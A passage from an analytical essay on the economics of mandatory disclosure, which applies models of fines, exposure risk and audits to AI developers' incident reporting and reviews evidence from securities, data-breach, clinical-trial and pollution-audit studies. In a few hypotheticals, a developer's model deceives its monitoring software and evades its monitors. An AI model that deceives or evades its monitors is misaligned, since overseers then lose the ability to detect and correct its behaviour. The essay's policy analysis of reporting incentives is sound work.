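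The worst seller in both papers is in a weak position because it cannot lie, everyone knows that it has the facts, and the people who judge its silence are the people who pay it. A developer whose model poses a catastrophic risk is in a stronger position. Most of the people whom a misused model might kill are neither the developer's customers nor its investors, so the model's price need not fall much when the developer says nothing about that danger. The developer also benefits from credulous buyers. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of buyers who always assume that a product is safe will raise profits for safer and less safe products alike, and weaken the incentive to disclose.

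### When silence is safe

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983, and Smith presents a simplified version of his model. The cost might be the price of verification, or the loss when a rival learns something useful. A company publishes only if its value is above a cut-off T, which satisfies

T − cost of disclosure = average value of the companies worth less than T

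In the example above, the average value of companies below the cut-off T is T/2, so the cut-off is twice the cost of disclosure. If disclosure costs $20 million, companies worth less than $40 million don't publish, and investors pay $20 million for each of them. Investors know that these companies have results and that the results are poor on average, but they can't tell which are mediocre and which are very bad. Once the cost reaches $50 million, no company publishes.

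Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has any information to withhold. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI companies have not tested their models and cannot prove it, and that these are worth $50 million each on average. Of the 900 that have tested, 216 are worth less than $24 million, and these average $12 million. If those 216 keep quiet, investors see 316 silent companies with an average value of about $24 million and pay that much for each. A company that knows it is worth $5 million gets $24 million by passing for an untested one. If half of all companies had not tested, the value below which tested companies keep quiet would rise to about $41 million.

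Smith finds the cost explanation more convincing where managers clearly have the information, such as when companies redact contracts they must file with the SEC. He thinks Dye's model may suit pharmaceutical research, where results arrive at times that outsiders don't know. Testing for dangerous AI capabilities is similar, since outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run or when they finished. In both models, the companies with the worst results say nothing.

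Annual reports avoid this problem because their due dates are public. Incident reports don't, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has anything to report, as in Dye's model. The models probably overstate how much firms hide, however. Managers disclose bad news more often than the models predict, as Smith notes, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

### The choice under a mandate

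A disclosure rule adds a penalty for silence. Let R be what it costs the firm to report, including lost customers, lawsuits, closer supervision and anything a rival learns. Let p be the probability that someone finds out if the firm stays silent, F the fine for not reporting, and D every other cost of being found out. A firm that cares only about money reports if

R < p(F + D)

which means that p must exceed R ÷ (F + D).

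Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software. Reporting this would cost the developer $50 million. If it stayed silent and the facts came out later, it would lose about $10 million more because of distrust over the cover-up, for a total of $60 million plus the fine. How likely must exposure be before the developer reports?

| Fine for not reporting | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
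|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| $1 million (California's maximum) | 82% |
| $10 million (the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53) | 71% |
| $200 million | 19% |
| $300 million (the EU's maximum for a developer with $10 billion in turnover) | 14% |

In this example, the $1 million fine lowers the break-even chance of exposure by little more than one percentage point. Almost all the pressure to report comes from D, the harm that exposure would do without any fine. If D were only $50 million, the same as the cost of an honest report, the fine would make reporting cheaper than silence only if the chance of exposure was above 98%.

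The inequality also shows why a fine may get firms to report small secrets but not large ones. Suppose exposure costs 20% more than reporting, before any fine, and the fine is $200 million. A developer with a secret that would cost $50 million to report will report it if the chance of exposure is above 19%. The threshold rises to 45% if reporting would cost $200 million, and to 63% if it would cost $500 million. A fine based on turnover, as in Europe, grows with the size of the company but not with the cost of reporting. Large harms are harder to hide, which partly offsets this problem, since a model that has killed people will have witnesses. But a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused has few witnesses outside the company, and could still be the most expensive thing to report.

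p rises when someone besides the developer can also report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, partly because some evidence suggests that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. Later sections give measured rates for p.

The inequality describes a firm that knows it owes a report and considers only its own gains and losses. Many firms report even when they expect to lose by it, because their lawyers insist or their staff think it right. The inequality can also overestimate how often firms report. An executive who would lose her job over a report this month may prefer a scandal in five years, when she will have left, even if the company can expect to lose more by staying silent. Franke and Simons (2023) warn in *Enforcement and disclosure* that enforcement can also change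 firms' incentives to disclose information voluntarily.

### Firms that cannot pay, and discounts for those that confess

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up is worth $55 million and reporting would again cost it $50 million. Exposure can cost it at most $55 million, however large the legal penalty, so reporting pays only if the chance of exposure is above 91%. If reporting would wipe the start-up out entirely, no fine will persuade it to report, because it might survive by staying silent. The largest AI companies can afford large fines, so this problem mainly concerns smaller developers and companies near bankruptcy. Other sanctions, such as personal liability for executives or a ban on selling the product, can still reach these firms, but they also depend on someone discovering what the firm didn't report.

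In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging offenders who confess slightly less than the fine they could expect if they stayed silent. Suppose breaking a safety rule carries a fine of $200 million and regulators catch one offender in ten, so the expected fine is $20 million. If the fine for those who confess is $19 million, confessing is cheaper on average. The deterrent against breaking the rule is almost unchanged, and the regulator need not investigate anyone who has confessed. In *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), Robert Innes added that offenders who confess can clean up early, while those who hide may let the damage spread. This benefit should be large for stolen model weights, because a warning is much more useful before the thief has used them.

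The argument in these papers depends on even the worst firm being able to pay its fine and fearing being caught. If an offender has only $30 million and a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine is $3 million. The law must then charge firms that confess less than $3 million, which makes breaking the rule cheap. AI adds another difficulty, because a discount on the fine helps when the fine is the main cost of confessing, and for an AI developer it may not be. In the example of the deceptive model, a firm facing a 10% chance of exposure and a $200 million fine expects to lose $26 million by staying silent and $50 million by reporting. Reporting would still be the more expensive choice if the state forgave the whole fine. The state would have to reduce the other costs of reporting, for example by keeping reports confidential or barring their use in lawsuits.

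### When a duty to report discourages testing

In the cases discussed so far, the firm already knew the bad news. A firm can also avoid learning it, and a disclosure rule can give it more reason to do so.

Suppose a developer can test its model for $5 million. The result is equally likely to be good, making the company worth $100 million, or bad, making it worth $40 million. Without a test, the company is worth the average, $70 million. Now suppose the law requires developers to publish any result, and they all obey. A developer that tests is left with $65 million on average after paying for the test. Investors know that a developer without a published result isn't hiding a bad one, so a developer that doesn't test keeps its $70 million and is better off not testing.

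Without the law, investors cannot tell whether a silent developer has skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. Because the test is cheap, they assume the result was bad and pay $40 million. The developer gets $65 million on average by testing and $40 million by not testing, so it tests. It publishes a good result and withholds a bad one, and investors correctly infer a bad result from its silence. The developer therefore tests and investors learn the result when disclosure is voluntary, but neither happens when it is mandatory. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite set out this paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

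Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended the argument to dangerous products. They concluded that firms test more under voluntary disclosure because they can keep quiet about unfavourable findings. Under a mandate, consumers learn more of what firms have found, but society can still be worse off because firms test less. The same holds if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault, the two rules are equivalent because firms no longer mind revealing the risk.

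Shavell argued in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that sellers who may hide bad findings can spend too much on gathering information. This seems a small worry for AI, where the potential harm is enormous compared with the cost of tests. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, such as learning whether a model writes good code. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons have far less commercial use, so a reporting duty is most likely to discourage those. SB 53's duty to summarise assessments of internal use has this weakness.

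A law can avoid the problem by requiring the test as well as the report, or at least by making the search visible. In *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) studied firms that can gather evidence about their suppliers' social and environmental impacts. If a firm does not know those impacts, the best rule lets it investigate in private and choose whether to publish, because this gives it a reason to look. If it already knows them, they favour open investigation and mandatory disclosure. An AI developer may not know a new model's abilities but may already know about an incident its engineers have dealt with, which is an argument for treating incident reports differently from test results.

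These models of testing assume that even the worst firm discloses what it knows when the law requires it. Laube and Böhme (2016) drop that assumption in a model of data breach reporting. Firms have little reason to report breaches on their own, so the regulator audits them and punishes those with unreported breaches. But an audit can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. If auditors find unreported breaches at ten firms and only four knew about them, fining all ten would punish six firms that concealed nothing, while fining none would let the other four go unpunished. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to set a sanction at which the law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help.

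Punishing ignorance at least gives firms a reason to look for problems, but they may spend too much on looking. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), which presents a companion model, found that firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some ways of enforcing the duty may shift their priorities back towards prevention. An AI auditor who finds a log of a model evading its monitors may not be able to tell from the log whether anyone at the company had read it. Internal messages would help to settle the question, so an auditor can do more with access to them than with technical records alone.

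### Models of AI disclosure

In two models from 2026, economists apply this reasoning to AI. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models voluntary warnings between competing AI laboratories. A laboratory tests its model and sometimes finds proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes the proof, defenders can protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But a rival can also infer that the laboratory is probably ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and may speed up its own research. This hurts a laboratory with a valuable lead more than one without, so the leaders withhold more warnings. Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that it assumes the cost of disclosure is the same for every firm. In Ding's model, the cost is highest for frontier firms.

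In Ding's worked example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. They publish 18% of theirs and other laboratories publish 28%, so the public hears of about one finding in five. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for publishing raises the two rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody had published. If laboratories in the first version of the example can also report confidentially to defenders, both kinds report between 31% and 33% of their findings, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk is then more than six times as large as without the confidential channel.

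Ding chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from data. The closest real case is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The result also depends on the size of the lead. If no rival could catch up, a warning would discourage competitors, and the leaders would have more reason to publish. In the model, a laboratory can withhold its findings but cannot forge or distort them.

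Under a mandatory rule, a leader's R includes the help that its report gives to rivals. Confidential filing, which California allows for incident reports, removes most of this cost. If confidentiality cut R from $50 million to $20 million in the earlier example, a $1 million fine would be enough to make reporting worthwhile at a 33% chance of exposure instead of 82%. But outsiders who cannot see the reports cannot notice that one is missing, so p falls as well. Ding proposes supplementing voluntary public warnings with compulsory evaluation logs, which an oversight body or outside evaluator would hold in confidence.

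*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the effort that a company selling AI puts into reducing harm. In the model, incident reporting increases this effort in proportion to the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the severity of the enforcement that follows. If one incident in ten gets through, the law has a tenth of the effect it would have with full reporting. Narrow scope, underreporting and weak follow-up all weaken this effect. Liability tied directly to actual harm also increases effort, and its direct effect doesn't depend on how much the company lets auditors see. Because the model uses a single probability for all reportable incidents, it cannot show whether the missing ones are trivial or severe.

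### How 90% compliance can cover 18% of the risk

An average like that can hide large differences between developers. Suppose ten developers must report a dangerous finding, and that their total expected harm is 100 units, with 2 from each of nine developers and 82 from the tenth. A developer that doesn't report has a 75% chance of being exposed, which is a generous assumption, and the fine is $1 million. For each of the nine, reporting would cost $5 million and exposure would cost $6 million plus the fine. For the tenth, reporting would cost $200 million and exposure would cost $240 million plus the fine.

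Each of the nine reports because $5 million is less than 75% of $7 million, which is $5.25 million. The tenth does not report because $200 million is more than 75% of $241 million, which is about $181 million. The compliance rate is 90%, but the share of risk covered is 18%. If only the tenth developer reported, compliance would fall to 10% and the share of risk covered would rise to 82%.

A fine alone would have to be about $27 million to persuade the tenth developer to report at this chance of exposure, and $560 million if the chance were 25%. If the fine stayed at $1 million, the tenth developer would report once the chance of exposure passed 83%. A regulator that wanted a high compliance rate would spend its time on the other nine, who are easier to persuade but together matter less than a quarter as much as the tenth.

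The calculation also leaves out developers the law doesn't reach. Suppose an eleventh developer, below the computing threshold or in another country, adds 50 units of expected harm. The share of risk covered falls to 18 ÷ 150, or 12%, while the official compliance rate stays at 90%.

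## What changed when disclosure became mandatory

Economic theory does not settle how much a reporting duty achieves, since a firm may obey it, evade it or stop looking for bad news. Researchers have therefore studied what happened after disclosure rules took effect. The more convincing studies are natural experiments, which compare firms or places that a law reached early with those it reached later. Simply comparing the years before and after a law is less reliable because too much else changes in the meantime.

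If identity theft falls by 10% in states that adopt a breach law and by 4% over the same years in states that don't, researchers using the difference-in-differences method attribute the extra 6 percentage points to the law. They assume that identity theft would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage in both groups.

The result is an average over everyone the law covers, so it can improve even if the firm that causes most of the harm changes nothing. The choice of data therefore matters. Share prices and filings cover only the firms that file, while victims' complaints also include harm from firms that stayed silent or that the law never covered. But complaints rarely show which firm was responsible.

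### Share prices after the securities acts

Economists have argued about whether the SEC protects investors since Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared new share issues from before and after its creation. He took large issues by industrial companies in 1923–28 and 1949–55 and followed their prices for five years. To strip out booms and slumps, he divided each share's price change by the change in the market average. A share that kept pace with the market scored 100, and one that rose 10% while the market rose 25% scored 88. These are the results as he first published them, with the standard deviation showing how widely the shares differed from one another:

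| Years after issue | Average score, 1923–28 | Average score, 1949–55 | Standard deviation, 1923–28 | Standard deviation, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

In both periods, buyers of new shares lost nearly a fifth of their money relative to the market within a year. The later issues did better after that, but Stigler attributed much of the difference to companies that had sold shares in 1928, just before the Depression. He concluded that registration had no important effect on the quality of new shares, and doubted that it had saved their buyers even one dollar after costs.

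The drop in the standard deviation puzzled him. His best guess was that the SEC had kept young companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 share issues in 1923–27 but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. According to Seligman (2024), a historian of the SEC, the economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman thought disclosure itself could explain the drop, because better information left investors with fewer surprises and made them warier of risky issues. Either way, many young and risky companies disappeared from the data, and we can't tell from share prices whether they became safer, closed down or raised money privately.

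Stigler also made calculation errors. When Friend and Herman corrected them, the later issues did better than the earlier ones in all five years. Stigler recalculated and found the same in four of the five, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Seligman adds that Stigler ignored dividends and did not match shares by how strongly their prices move with the market. A worse problem, which no recalculation can fix, is that Stigler had no comparison group, and a depression and a world war separate the two periods.

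In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston studied companies on the New York Stock Exchange that already published accounts before the 1934 act. Some had disclosed their sales figures and others had not, so the act required more new disclosure from the second group. He found no sign that investors had gained from the new requirements. SEC commissioner A. A. Sommer replied the same year in a speech, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market: The Other Side* (Sommer, 1973). The act also brought both groups under federal enforcement, so if enforcement improved everybody's accounts, Benston's comparison would miss most of the benefit.

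Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, used Benston's two groups again but looked at share prices in the three days around each earnings announcement instead of long-run returns. If investors trust the accounts more, prices should move further in response to the same amount of good or bad news. After the act they did, and the increase was larger among companies that had withheld their sales. It was also larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. Binz and Graham suspect that enforcement mattered more than the sales figures themselves, because the stronger response appeared at once, while companies began to publish sales figures only gradually.

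This is the best evidence from the 1930s that a mandate changed firms that had been withholding information. But those firms were disproportionately older and smaller, and keeping sales figures from competitors is very different from committing fraud. Scholars also disagree about whether fraud fell. Benston searched earlier writing and found no evidence that fraud had been more common before the act, while Seligman searched again and found that it had been much more common. Binz and Graham point out that some practices now treated as misconduct, such as insider trading, were legal in the early 1900s, so writers at the time would not have called them fraud.

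### The 1964 extension

For thirty years the periodic reporting rules applied mainly to companies listed on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended them to large companies whose shares traded through dealers, or "over the counter". Listed companies already followed the rules, so they make a natural comparison group.

*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the companies most affected rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around when the companies announced that they had begun to comply. Over the longer period from when the law was proposed to when it took effect, those shares returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than shares in listed companies of similar size and valuation. Gains this large suggest that outside shareholders had been paying less for these companies' shares, either because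 they couldn't see what managers were doing or because they could see it but couldn't stop it.

The longer window is the weaker evidence, since many things can move share prices over that much time. Greenstone and colleagues also could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who might have been overpaying themselves. Binz and Graham note that the cause of the gain is disputed. Greenstone and colleagues attribute it to managers focusing more on shareholders, while other researchers argue that better information may have made it cheaper for the companies to raise money.

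An average rise of 3.5% could also include bad news at a few companies. If 95 firms gain 4% and five lose 6%, the average is 3.5%, which does not reveal the five that would matter most to a regulator. The law also left out smaller over-the-counter companies, and a firm near the threshold could try to stay below it.

### Identity theft after breach laws

Breach notification gave researchers a better setting, because the states adopted their laws one by one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) counted the identity theft complaints that people in each state sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in each six-month period from 2002 to 2009. By then, 45 states had a law. They removed permanent differences between states and trends common to all of them, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other fraud complaints and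 related credit laws. With these adjustments, complaints fell by 5.7% after a state adopted a breach law (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%).

That is about 13,600 fewer complaints a year, against an average of about 239,000. The abstract that Romanosky and colleagues published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* gives a slightly larger drop of 6.1%. They presented an earlier version, with data up to 2007, at a workshop in 2008. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports its estimate as just 2% on average, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes its conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant. In the later version, the drop was 4.1% and only marginally significant when the researchers measured complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total. The laws probably did some good, but the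 estimated size of the effect depends on modelling choices.

Two biases could make the effect look smaller than it is. A law may prompt more victims to complain, which hides part of any real fall in theft. The laws also apply according to where customers live, so a company in a state without one could still have reason to tighten its security if it had customers in California. Romanosky and colleagues checked for both problems, the first by tracking how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft, and their main result held.

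However, the paper describes the 5.7% as a drop in identity theft caused by breaches, while the FTC's complaints cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets and phishing. If breaches cause 30% of identity theft, as one estimate suggests, and the laws affected nothing else, the laws must have prevented about a fifth of breach-related theft. In an FTC survey, only 12% of victims traced the theft to a dealing with a firm, although 56% had no idea of the cause. If breaches cause only 12% of identity theft, the laws would have had to prevent nearly half of breach-related theft. That is hard to reconcile with how people respond to notification letters. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 consumers in one large breach, at the data broker ChoicePoint, used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

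In this study, strict laws reduced identity theft no more than weaker ones. Romanosky and colleagues classed a law as strict if it required notice whenever someone had probably acquired the data, covered businesses, data brokers and government bodies, and let victims sue. Most of the drop seemed to come about a year after a law was adopted, and the effect seemed to fade later, perhaps because people paid attention to the first letters and then stopped.

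Kesari (2024) analyzed the FTC data again, using a method designed for laws adopted at different times. The method compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of states that had no such law and whose earlier complaints followed the same path. Kesari also separated the laws by what they required. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen reproduced, the basic duty to notify customers had only small effects. Laws that also required firms to notify a state regulator cut identity theft reports by about 10%, while laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches raised them by 4%.

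A regulator who receives the notice can compare it with other complaints, ask what went wrong and sue, while a customer who receives a form letter can do little of this. The 4% rise has at least two possible explanations: frequent notices may tire people until they miss the serious ones, or they may teach more victims where to complain.

### Did firms protect data better?

Lawmakers also hoped that the embarrassment of having to send breach notices would make firms invest in security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* applies difference-in-differences to the laws that states enacted between 2003 and 2018 and reports no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, gives reasons to expect this result, including that firms may insure against the cost.

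Counts of known breaches are a poor measure of a disclosure law's effect on security, because the law itself brings many breaches to light. Suppose firms in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and 40 become public. A law then cuts breaches to 80, and half of them become public. The public count is still 40, although breaches have fallen by a fifth. Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts for this reason.

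Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested the mechanism instead, by asking whether customers punish a breached firm. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. Using 20 weeks of debit card sales processed by one large bank for 302 Home Depot stores, they compared the 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere to go. They found no extra loss of sales at the stores near a Lowe's.

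They read this as a sign that the laws may not work, which seems too strong. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of roughly 15%, though the figures for store visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison detects only differences between the two groups, so it would miss any effect if customers everywhere bought less. The case is also weak evidence of the effect of a legal duty to disclose, since the journalist Brian Krebs disclosed the breach before Home Depot did.

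Most other evidence suggests that disclosing a breach costs a firm little. Acquisti and colleagues found in 2006 that a firm's share price fell by about 0.6% on the day it disclosed, and soon recovered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, yet its quarterly profit was 47% higher a year later. If disclosure costs this little, firms have less reason to hide breaches, but the prospect of disclosure also gives them little reason to prevent them. Romanosky and colleagues do cite 2007 research by the Samuelson law clinic at Berkeley as a sign that firms were investing in security after the laws were introduced, but it does not show how much firms would have spent anyway as hacking grew.

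### The SEC's cyber-incident rule

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule to inform investors, rather than victims, about cyber incidents. A listed company must disclose an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The deadline therefore depends on the company's own judgement, which it must reach without unreasonable delay. Most companies had to comply from December 2023.

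The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the first year of mandatory disclosure and counted about 60% more disclosed incidents than before. Fewer than one filing in ten described the incident's material effects. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to use a different section of the form for incidents that were immaterial or still under assessment, which suggests that many had filed before they knew whether an incident was material.

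Cautious lawyers would produce this pattern by filing early and committing to little, which leaves investors to guess. The count leaves out companies that decided an incident was immaterial and did not disclose it. The rule's effect will be hard to measure because it reached nearly all listed companies at the same time. Smaller companies had until June 2024, but that gives researchers a comparison group for only six months, and hackers may treat smaller companies differently from large ones.

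### Hospitals and clinical trials

Canada extended mandatory reporting beyond manufacturers to hospitals. Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act in 2014, after a campaign by the father of Vanessa Young, a 15-year-old who died in 2000 while taking the stomach drug cisapride. Since December 16, 2019, hospitals have had to report serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents to the regulator, Health Canada, within 30 days of documenting them. Hospitals have less reason than manufacturers to hide reactions because they don't profit from the drug. But their staff are busy and have some fear of blame, and hospitals don't have to report reactions that nobody documented.

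Within three months of the reporting duty taking effect, the pandemic had changed who was in hospital, which drugs they received and how much time nurses had for forms, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. The duty also began everywhere in Canada on the same day, which left no province without it to compare against. Doctors and pharmacists outside hospitals still report voluntarily, but the pandemic disrupted their work in different ways, which makes them a poor comparison group. Even a clear rise in hospital reports would not show whether Health Canada had used them to find new dangers and act.

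The largest change in these studies was in clinical trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov, which required them to declare in advance which outcome they would judge the treatment by.

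A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and one of these will often improve by chance. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the results can pick that one. Nearly half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so without registration many more might have reported a success.

However, the study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Ordinary heart care improved greatly over these decades, which made it harder for new treatments to beat, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Registration is unlikely to be the only cause of a fall from 57% to 8%, but the fall is too large to dismiss. The trials were also publicly funded, and their researchers had careers and reputations at stake but usually no product to sell, so the result is weaker evidence of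 how a company with a dangerous drug would respond.

### Why the effects differ in size

In the three fields, mandates improved information more clearly than they reduced harm. Share prices responded more to earnings after 1934 and trial results became less favorable after registration, while the fall in identity theft was modest and its estimated size depended on the method used. Part of the reason is the number of steps between the report and the outcome. An investor can act on an earnings figure within minutes, while a breach letter helps only if the firm notices the breach and writes in time, and the recipient reads the letter and does something that stops the thief.

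The losses at each step multiply. In the FTC's survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Suppose breaches cause 30% of identity theft, firms detect and announce half of those breaches in time, 56% of recipients read the letter, and half of those readers act effectively. The letters then prevent 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.56 × 0.50, or about 4%, of identity theft. Both 50% figures are guesses, but any reasonable numbers give a small result, even if every firm obeys the law.

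Enforcement also explains some of the variation. The gains after 1934 were larger where the SEC was more active, and the largest effect Kesari found came from notices to regulators. The "strict" breach laws that made no difference in the earlier study imposed broader duties and included a right to sue, which help little if nobody can trace a theft to the firm that lost the data.

Timing mattered most in clinical trials, where researchers register before anyone knows the result and so have nothing yet to hide. By contrast, a firm that discovers a data breach or a dangerous side effect already knows how much damage reporting it will do. A rule requiring AI developers to name their safety tests before running them would have the same advantage as trial registration, though developers could still choose easy tests.

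Comparing the sizes of these effects can also mislead because the studies count different populations. The 1964 estimates cover only companies that registered and whose shares continued trading. The identity theft figures cover everyone who complained, including victims of firms that never sent a letter, and those firms lower the estimated effect. The drop of about 6% is therefore a better measure of what a law does to total harm, but it can't show whether the most careless firms improved.

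## Randomised trials of audits and outside scrutiny

Unlike a natural experiment, a randomised trial assigns treatment by lot, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. Lawmakers rarely impose rules this way, but there are useful trials of polluting factories in India, taxpayers in Denmark, listed companies in the United States and doctors in Portugal. The Indian and Danish trials suggest that honest reporting depends on who pays the auditor and who else holds the information, though the other two fit that idea less well.

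### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm may serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor who files false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the tests and visits for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking samples.

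Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test new audit rules at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each factory under the new rules got a randomly chosen auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

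Towards the end of the trial, the engineers took surprise readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met it, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19% of the engineers', were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading would show compliance without attracting attention.

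Across all pollutants, the share of readings that met the legal limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' checks. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Audit firms that worked for both groups of factories at the same time reported more violations at the factories where the central fund paid them. The new rules therefore changed how the same auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

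Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the fall came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, although the estimates for individual parts of the distribution are imprecise. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A regulator who counted only compliant readings would therefore have missed most of the fall in pollution.

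The size of that fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for not capping them, including the factories' records of past violations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

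The dirtiest factories probably cleaned up because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator ordered a factory's power cut off or threatened to close it in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Truthful audits would have achieved much less if the worst offenders had faced the same mild penalties as other factories.

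The reform had no significant effect on the share of factories that submitted no audit. That share was about 30% each year under the new rules, even though the law allowed the regulator to close factories for not submitting one. Some had shut down or claimed that the rule didn't cover them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories under the old rules were avoiding submitting audits. Better auditors make reports more truthful, but somebody still has to notice missing reports and act on them.

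The trial could not test the parts of the reform separately, and they may depend on each other. An auditor given only higher pay could take the money and keep inventing numbers, and surprise checks alone would not stop clients from preferring lenient auditors. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this is a before-and-after comparison within the trial. Two years may also be too short to show whether the engineers who repeated the readings would eventually collude with the auditors.

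### Income that somebody else also reports

An auditor can find out what a firm knows, but it is cheaper to collect the same information from someone else who already has it. For example, employers report wages and banks report interest to the tax office, so if a worker leaves her salary off her return, the office already has a record of it.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) studied 42,784 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The audits found that taxpayers had failed to declare only 0.3% of the income that a third party also reported, compared with 37% of the income that only they reported.

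Third parties reported 95% of all income. Out of every 100,000 kroner, taxpayers hid roughly 285 of the 95,000 that third parties reported and about 1,850 of the other 5,000. Overall evasion was only about 2%, but some 87% of the hidden income came from the 5% that third parties did not report. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the research, attributes the low rate of evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

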